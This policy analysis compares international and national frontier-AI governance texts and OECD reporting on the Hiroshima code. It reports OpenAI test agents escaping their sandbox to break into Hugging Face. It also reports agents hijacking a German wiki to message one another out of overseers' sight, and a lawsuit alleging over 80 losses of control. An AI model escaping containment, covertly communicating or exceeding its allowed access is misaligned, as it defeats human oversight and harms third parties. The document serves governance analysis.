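Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, obtain information from developers and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. An official running such a system would need a definition of the models concerned, a list of dangerous capabilities, a way to test for them and a threshold at which action is required. The official would also need access for public testers, incident reports and the power to order a developer to stop. The table compares the three texts on each point.

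| Requirement | OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the models | None; covers all AI systems | The "most advanced" systems | Models that match or exceed today's most advanced, and some narrow ones |
| Dangerous capabilities | None listed | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation |
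| Tests | Risk management, but no tests of capabilities | Internal and independent tests at several stages | Tests by developers; governments to work on metrics and tools |
| Threshold | "Unreasonable safety risk" | "Substantial risks" | None |
| Access for public testers | None | None | None, but governments should develop "public sector capability" |
| Incident reports | None | To other developers and, "as appropriate", to authorities | None |
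| Duty to stop | None | Developers should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks | None |

An official could not use any of the definitions to draw up a list of developers to contact. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was too imprecise to use in a regulation. As a first step, they suggested looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, although good data and better algorithms can produce a strong model with less. None of the three texts adopted even this rough measure.

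The Hiroshima code has the best list of capabilities, but its main omission is models that deceive the people in charge of them. In the July paper, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, attacking computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception. The code covers the first three in some form. On the fourth, it mentions models that copy themselves but not deception. The Bletchley Declaration does refer to "issues of control", but it does not name any capability that would cause them, and the instruction to test is in the code rather than the Declaration.

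In 2023, nobody had a good method for testing frontier AI. The UK government described safety testing of frontier AI as "ad-hoc", without established standards or scientific grounding. Testers could observe how a model responded to selected inputs, but could not try every input or reliably infer what it would do in new situations. Researchers studying models' internal workings had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of small experimental models. The G7 understandably did not prescribe a method, but it did say that testing should take place "in secure environments", a phrase that attracted little attention at the time.

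The OECD and the G7 described risk thresholds only in adjectives. Participants at Bletchley went further in discussion, according to the UK government's summary. Some suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. This presumption would apply either to all current models or only to those above certain capability levels, which would act as "gates" before deployment. Another suggestion was to limit how often a system may fail or surprise its users. The participants left these proposals for later summits.

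Government testers gained their access not through the declaration but through the testing plan of 2 November, which ten AI companies and divisions had joined. According to the UK government's statement of the outcome, governments would see to external tests of models "developed within their countries", so in 2023 most of the work fell to the United States and Britain. Countries such as Australia and Italy would depend on those two to share the results, which they planned to do only where this was safe and appropriate. Under the Hiroshima code, by contrast, developers should employ independent testers but can choose them.

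Only the G7 code covers incident reporting. The G7 asked developers to "work towards" it, but did not define an incident or set a deadline, and let each company decide which authority was relevant. The OECD's 2019 description of the AI system lifecycle mentioned that someone might decide to retire a system during operation, but created no duty to do so. The OECD added its provision on overriding systems in 2024. Of the three texts, only the code states, in its preamble, that there are systems developers should not build. None of the three provides for liability or international inspection.

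### The argument for a separate summit

If the G7 was already listing weapons and self-replication, it is fair to ask why Britain needed to invite 27 other countries to a new meeting. The case for doing so can be set out as three premises:

1. Frontier risk differs in kind from the risks that existing texts covered.
2. No existing body had a mandate to deal with it.
3. Each existing body lacked either China or the technical capacity.

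Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier AI differs in kind from other AI: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it, and models can spread quickly. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also thought frontier AI unusual enough to justify the summit's focus, but did not want governments to neglect other AI.

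Misuse is the weakest of the three reasons. The OECD had covered "foreseeable use or misuse" since 2019, and governments have long regulated chemicals and pathogens that could kill many people. The spread of models is a better reason, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the UK government pointed out that removing such a model's safety features was relatively cheap. Keeping a model on the developer's own computers helps only partly. Researchers had used the answers of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model available only online, to train a freely downloadable model called Alpaca that lacked the original's safety features. Unexpected capabilities also undermine the OECD's approach of judging risk by use, since users kept finding abilities that developers had missed before release. The premise is therefore sound, though mainly for reasons other than the severity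 of the harm.

No existing body had made frontier risk its main task before the Bletchley summit, but the G7 and the OECD had mandates broad enough to cover it. The G7 added weapons and self-replication to its code's list of risks without needing new instructions, and the OECD's digital policy committee had general responsibility for AI. Only the Global Partnership on AI was hindered by its rules. The approaching summit may have led the G7 to hurry its code, but the list of risks came from the US government, which had published it in July.

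Each existing body lacked China or technical capacity. The G20 included China but had no secretariat or experts of its own, while the OECD had both but did not include China. The UN included China and had just set up an advisory body on AI, but it could not test a model. The British discussion paper acknowledged that hardly any government had that capacity in 2023. The summit did not combine Chinese participation with technical capacity either. China signed the declaration, which contains no agreement to test anything, but was not included in the testing plan. All ten countries that supported the plan were adherents to the OECD Recommendation, so they could have agreed it at the OECD.

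The argument therefore supports a meeting at which China and the United States would acknowledge the same danger, but it gives much less support for a new forum on testing. Britain had a better, practical reason for a summit, which was that it could choose one subject and a date, and companies and ministers would come.

### Did frontier risk displace present harms?

Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". Making Science Public quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, who saw no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed to systems already in use in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that were inaccurate and biased against people of colour. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from these problems. The day before the summit, Stilgoe and others discussed policing, workers' rights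 and the climate impact of AI at a separate event.

The declaration gives this criticism some support. It calls bias, privacy and other present concerns "critically important" and affirms that addressing them is urgent, but its agenda for future work and the research network that the countries promised to support both deal with frontier risk. The discussion paper was more balanced, with passages on disinformation, lost jobs and biased training data. The chair's summary records that participants differed on which risks should come first, and that many wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy.

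It is harder to show that anyone lost protection as a result. The EU continued to negotiate its AI Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, and the Council of Europe continued to negotiate its treaty on AI and human rights. The G7 listed discrimination and privacy alongside weapons. Frontier risk clearly displaced present harms from the centre of the British summit, but Stilgoe's and Sharkey's remarks don't show whether it also took money or officials' time away from work on those harms.

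Sharkey's point about biased systems remains valid whether or not the frontier risks were imaginary. The claim that they were imaginary has become harder to defend, because by 2026 AI agents had escaped their developers' control and attacked another company.

### Safety institutes, the Seoul commitments and binding law

National AI safety institutes began to supply the missing tests. The UK government said the British institute's "first milestone" was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and a network of institutes met in San Francisco that November. Britain has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States has replaced it with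 "standards and innovation". The institutes gave governments staff who can examine a model but no right to see one, and the British and American institutes rely on agreements with companies for access.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define a threshold at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. This was the first international text to combine a threshold with a promise to stop. The signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, even though China's government had stayed out of the testing plan.

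Each company sets its own threshold, however, and can change it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise to stop when stopping would be expensive, which is when a government would most want them to keep it.

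The OECD concentrated on information. In 2024 it defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 it added a common reporting format. The distinction allows authorities to collect reports of near-misses, though the OECD cannot require anyone to submit them. Its expert group on AI futures, which participants at Bletchley had praised, included cyberattacks and poorly aligned systems among its priority risks in 2024. By then the OECD had a much clearer account of the dangers than in 2019, but it still had no means of testing for them.

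Legislators in the EU and California went further. The table compares the Seoul commitments with EU law and California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Strictest rules presumed to apply above 10^25 computing operations in training | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
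| Threshold for action | Each company sets its own | Companies must assess and mitigate systemic risk | Companies publish their own |
| Access for public testers | Left to the company | The Commission can request access to a model | None |
| Incident reports | No specific duty | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Certain incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Duty to stop | A promise not to develop or deploy | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall | None |

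The EU's powers are the most complete. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission of those models and reduce their systemic risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and intends to use its stronger powers only if those discussions fail.

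The EU AI Office may not have the staff to do much more. The Next Web counted 36 people in the responsible unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and cites a recommendation to increase the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The legal right to examine a model, which no government had at the time of the Bletchley summit, is of little use without people who know how to examine one.

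### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent such attacks. Agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find information about the test. About 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

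The event combined two concerns from the Bletchley Declaration, cybersecurity and "unintended issues of control". The governments at Bletchley assumed that safety testing was a remedy for frontier risk, but the harm at OpenAI came from a test. Their plan for government testing did not cover the security of a company's own tests and would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI is an AI actor under the OECD Recommendation, so it should have managed the risk at every stage, including testing. The 2019 text refers to "safety" risk, which is an awkward description of a break-in that injured nobody. The current text, revised in 2024, also covers "security" risks and mechanisms for overriding a system, but it does not give any authority the right to ask OpenAI whether it had such a mechanism.

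The Hiroshima code fits the case better than either of the other texts. It is addressed to developers like OpenAI, and it calls for them to test for offensive cyber capabilities and to run tests in secure environments. OpenAI was testing for those capabilities when it failed to keep the test environment secure. The code's actions on monitoring after release and public reports on new releases would not have applied to all the models, because one had not been released. G7 leaders had also asked developers to share information about incidents and "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". OpenAI published an account and a longer report in August, but the code sets no deadline for doing so. The OECD's reporting framework for the code covers companies' general practices, not individual incidents.

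Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI set its own threshold, and no outsider has the authority to decide whether the models had crossed it.

#### The European and Californian rules

In July, EU law already required developers to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the Commission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision. But the power to punish developers for failing to do so began only on 2 August, after the attack. It is also debatable whether the break-in counts as a "serious incident", since the Act defines the term by consequences such as serious harm to health or property.

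A different case suggests that it might. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. If that incident was reportable, an attack on a working company would seem to be as well. However, a company may file as a precaution, so the filing does not prove that the law required it.

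California's law did not require the attack to be reported to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the reportable incidents, which include loss of control that causes death or injury and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The attack did far less harm than this. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but not when they do so in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

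This is a serious flaw in a law about dangerous capabilities. Incidents are reported so that people can learn from them before a worse one happens, and California's threshold excludes most of the useful cases. New York legislators had considered a better rule. Their bill at the time covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

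California had also considered stricter rules in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack, though he has an interest in saying so. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time, but an audit would not have needed OpenAI's permission, unlike the investigation by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent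 root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and could take months.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that it had commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

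The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, but the court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The more important request is for an order making OpenAI end the practices the state considers unlawful. A judge could enforce such an order, unlike the G7's request that developers test in secure environments.

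## Accountability: how companies report on the Hiroshima code

Organisations report on the Hiroshima code through a voluntary questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The G7 has no court or regulator to enforce the code. Whether this reporting amounts to accountability depends on how accountability is defined. The OECD Recommendation made accountability its fifth principle in 2019 but did not state to whom AI actors should answer, or how.

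In practice, accountability can mean any of four things. A developer can publish a policy, such as a commitment to have outside experts test every model before release. It can report on the policy by naming the experts and describing what they found. Someone independent can check the report against the test records. And an authority can penalise the developer if the tests never took place. If a developer only publishes a policy, the public knows what it intends to do but cannot know whether it did it.

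Under the 2023 code, developers were to disclose their policies for governing and managing risk, and to publish transparency reports on significant new releases. The G7 assigned no one to check these reports and set no penalties. It promised only to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others.

### From monitoring to self-reporting

Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made wider use of the code a priority. After digital ministers returned to the promise in their Trento Declaration of 15 March, the G7's working group on digital matters asked the OECD for "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application" of the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD helped to draft a questionnaire, with advice from companies, universities and civil society. Between 9 July and 6 September,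 20 organisations from ten countries tested it, including developers, start-ups, research institutes and specialist AI auditing firms. Many companies already described their safety practices under other schemes, so the OECD was then to compare its draft with those schemes and remove duplication.

The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the G7 had published the code.

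Monitoring of the Hiroshima code came to rely on organisations' reports about themselves. The OECD publishes these reports and analyses them as a group, but does not verify them. According to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), being listed as a participant is neither an official endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The framework standardised reporting but added no independent checks or penalties.

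### The seven parts of the questionnaire

The first version had 39 questions in seven parts, which together cover the code's eleven actions.

| Part | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests its systems, learns from incidents and uses outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | What it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects privacy, copyright and model weights |
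| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits, test results and training data |
| 4. Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | How risk management fits into the organisation, how staff learn the rules, and how it records and shares incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Whether users can tell that they are dealing with AI or with something AI has made |
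| 6. Research and investment | 4 | Its work on safety and on social and environmental risks |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | Its work on beneficial uses, digital literacy and the Sustainable Development Goals |

Some of the wording comes from earlier documents. Part 3 refers to "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", the phrase the G7 took from the White House commitments in 2023. Part 7 has "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI", which is from the OECD Recommendation. But the list of dangers the G7 took from the White House is missing. None of the 39 questions mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replication, so an organisation could answer every one without discussing the most severe risks in the code.

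The OECD had also dropped the code's restriction to the most advanced systems. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026; HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process) quotes the framework's definition of advanced AI, which is essentially the OECD's general definition of an AI system. Any organisation that developed or deployed AI and was based in an eligible country could therefore take part. This may explain why the questions were worded so generally, since few participants could have said anything useful about self-replication.

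### One question and two answers

Question 1c asks organisations to describe how they test a system, for example by red-teaming, to judge its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A complete answer would cover who does the testing and when, what they look for, what result would hold a model back and who makes that decision.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains one of the more detailed answers. Before releasing its model GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to several versions of the model over several months, while OpenAI was still adding safeguards. OpenAI also says that the British and American safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, have tested its models, and it points to published results for a later model, o1.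 Outsiders can follow this up with the organisations named, which could confirm or deny their part.

OpenAI doesn't explain in this answer what would have made GPT-4o unfit for release. It comes closer under question 1a, on how it classifies risks. The company needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it deploys a model with a "High" capability score or further develops one with a "Critical" score. These are real thresholds, but OpenAI assigns the scores and decides which safeguards are sufficient.

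Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c with one sentence that refers readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers are similar. The answer to 1c is weak, but it is not evidence of weak testing, because the hub may well contain more than OpenAI wrote. Web pages can change, however, so someone who later wants to know what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025 would need a copy of the page from that month.

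Question 1d, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, produced even less. Both companies answered "yes".

A company can also give a long answer that leaves out the main danger. In response to question 2c, on testing in secure environments, OpenAI wrote that it restricts access to approved users, keeps logs and monitors activity, citing sensitive data and the risk of leaks. These measures mainly stop unauthorised people from getting in and information from getting out. OpenAI did not describe how it would contain an agent that tried to leave the test environment, as its agents did fifteen months later when they broke into Hugging Face. The OECD had not asked about this, and the procedure included no step that would have prompted a follow-up question.

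### Who reported

The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Five more organisations had reported by late November. On 4 May 2026 the total was 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an American advocacy group in the process's community of partners. Organisations could report at any time, but only six did in the year after the first batch.

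Bogen and colleagues list 24 of the 25 reporting organisations. Japan had nine of them and the United States seven. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, whose governments had helped to write the code. Eighteen were large enterprises, including several telecommunications companies. The South Korean organisation was a school, Fayston Preparatory School. Microsoft's report is the longest, at 60 pages, while Fayston's is 14 pages and Anthropic's is ten.

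Five of the seven companies that made the White House commitments took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two, Meta and Inflection, did not, and neither did xAI, Mistral or Cohere. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

Only organisations based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in an adherent to the OECD Recommendation, could report on the code, so Chinese developers could not have taken part. The same rule excluded organisations from as many as 13 countries in the Friends Group, the governments that support the Hiroshima texts. These countries included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, which had all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the reporting framework to the whole Friends Group.

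#### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It kept the seven parts, but several questions now combine checkboxes with space for a description. Model developers, application developers and deployers can each focus on the questions that suit their role, and the framework includes new questions on AI agents. The changes address complaints from the first round, when small firms in particular struggled with questions about matters only their suppliers knew.

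The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations promised to complete the new version. Mistral and Cohere were on the list this time, as were OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and many French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on it, though a company can report without having promised to.

By the end of September the OECD had received 31 reports, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. That is more in four months than in the whole first round, but it also means that at least 20 of the organisations that had promised to report had not yet done so. The OECD has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next full analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

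The new format makes it possible to count how many organisations report a given practice. In the first round, an analyst had to decide whether a paragraph about "robust processes" described a particular practice, whereas organisations now indicate this themselves by ticking a box. But ticking a box takes less effort than describing a test, and the OECD is no better able to check a tick than a paragraph. How informative the reports are will depend largely on how fully organisations use the space for descriptions.

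### Testing, thresholds and incidents in the first round

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It compared the reports and looked for common practices, so its findings describe what the organisations claim to do.

According to the OECD summary *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations used red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to look for weaknesses, and the larger technology firms had more advanced methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Organisations also had plans for responding to incidents and showed "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures", though the basis for that comparison is unclear because there was no earlier reporting round. Watermarks and other technical marks of AI-generated content were still rare, and mostly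 at the trial stage in larger firms.

Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the fullest independent study. They read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the industry as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the study is more critical than the OECD's.

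It confirmed that companies describe red-teaming and safety evaluations, but found that they rarely give error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show how well the tests work. Most did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are trying out. The developers of foundation models relied heavily on their own published policies and were vague about how these work in practice. Telecommunications and IT services firms described their ethics committees and legal reviews methodically but said little about frontier risk.

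The questions are partly to blame. Many asked whether an organisation does something, which a company can answer truthfully in a sentence. The first questionnaire also asked how organisations handle and share information about incidents, but not what incidents they had experienced. A reader could learn that a company has an incident response plan, but not whether it has ever used it.

### AI agents in the second round

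Of the 31 organisations that reported under version 2.0, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Some have a few internal research agents, while others offer agents to customers for tasks such as legal research. The table shows how many of the 26 described particular ways of dealing with the risks.

| Practice described | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
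| Specific ways of identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How agents fit into risk management over the system's lifecycle | 16 | 62% |
| Assessment of the whole system, beyond the model itself | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for frontier risk. How much harm an agent can do depends on the tools it can use, the data it can read and the other systems it can reach. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous if it has a password and an internet connection. The eight organisations take these factors into account. One of them has fewer than ten employees and examines each tool for what it "could do without human action", so the method does not require a large safety department.

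The other 18 may also assess whole systems without reporting it. But most of the reports contain no sign of such assessments, even though they date from the months around the attack on Hugging Face, when one would expect organisations to describe any they carried out.

### Flexibility and comparison

The OECD and the G7 wanted the framework to make organisations' practices comparable, but the first round largely failed to do this. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described their practices as a whole, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore have one report on a company's general policy and another on a single product.

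Participants object strongly to any ranking of reports, and told the OECD that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. The objection has some merit as long as nobody checks the answers, because a ranking would reward confident writing and punish a company that admitted a failure. But Bogen and colleagues point out that an organisation with better practices than its rivals gains little from reporting if readers cannot see the difference. Companies with weaker practices have reason to want that difference to stay hidden.

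Independent checks would do more to solve this than a ranking. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. An auditor could ask a company for records of the red-teaming it described under question 1c. They also suggest that governments consider reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. This would give companies a financial reason to report, but without audits it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

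### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Supporters of the framework argue that public reports let organisations learn from one another and settle on common terms, and that a company can use much of the same material to comply with the law. They do not claim that the framework can replace regulation. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter cite a June 2026 comparison by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 deal with matters that the EU AI Act or its code of practice also covers. Of these, 58 per cent have "strong or partial alignment" with the EU requirements, which is about 46 per cent of all the questions.

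A company can also save effort by reusing evidence it has prepared for the EU when it reports to the OECD, as Ségerie and Salter describe. Reusing an OECD report to comply with EU law is less useful, because the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the practices common to the reports may therefore have come from EU legislation.

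The two systems differ most on incident reporting. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include details of the harm, the sequence of events and the root cause.

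| | Reporting framework | EU AI Act and code of practice, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | The Act is binding; signing the code of practice is voluntary |
| Main reader | The public | The EU AI Office |
| Subject | An organisation's general practices | Particular models and incidents |
| Timing | At any time, with yearly updates invited | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
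| Independent check | None | The Commission can request access to a model |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

A clear advantage of the framework is that anyone can read the reports. A journalist can compare OpenAI's answer on secure testing with what happened in July 2026, whereas a report to the AI Office may stay with the officials who receive it. The framework also reaches organisations outside the EU and those whose systems fall below the Act's threshold for the most capable models.

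Japan, which began the Hiroshima process and supplied more of the first reports than any other country, is now considering legal duties for AI companies. On 18 November 2026, a working group at Japan's Cabinet Office presented an outline for revising the country's AI law. Providers of powerful AI that others could misuse for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The same rules would apply to foreign companies. Penalties would apply only to providers that fail to report or disobey an order, so a company that honestly reported a problem would not be fined for the problem itself. The plan is still an outline, but it would add the legal consequence that the G7 left out of voluntary reporting, and it covers several dangers missing from the OECD's first questionnaire.

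### Evidence of changed behaviour

There is little evidence that reporting has changed what organisations do. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, since someone has to collect answers from all of them. A company may also discover that nobody can answer a question about insider threats, which is useful to know even if no one reads its report.

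But these are the impressions of organisations that chose to take part, and better communication does not necessarily make models safer. In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked participants whether completing the questionnaire had helped change their internal policies, but did not publish a count of the answers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first participants, mostly Japanese companies and four from the United States, and learned more about why they had reported than about what they had changed as a result.

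No study has compared participants' practices with those of similar organisations that did not report, or with the participants' own practices before they reported. Companies such as Microsoft and Google had safety teams and published policies before the framework existed, so the fact that they report red-teaming does not show that the framework caused it. Meta and xAI, which did not take part, could in principle serve as a comparison, but they differ from the participants in many other ways.

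Repeated reports from the same organisation would be better evidence. Fourteen of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues list promised in May 2026 to report again under version 2.0. If OpenAI's next report described how it isolates agents during tests, its disclosure at least would have changed. Someone would have to inspect the test environment to learn whether the practice had changed too, and the framework gives nobody the right to do that.
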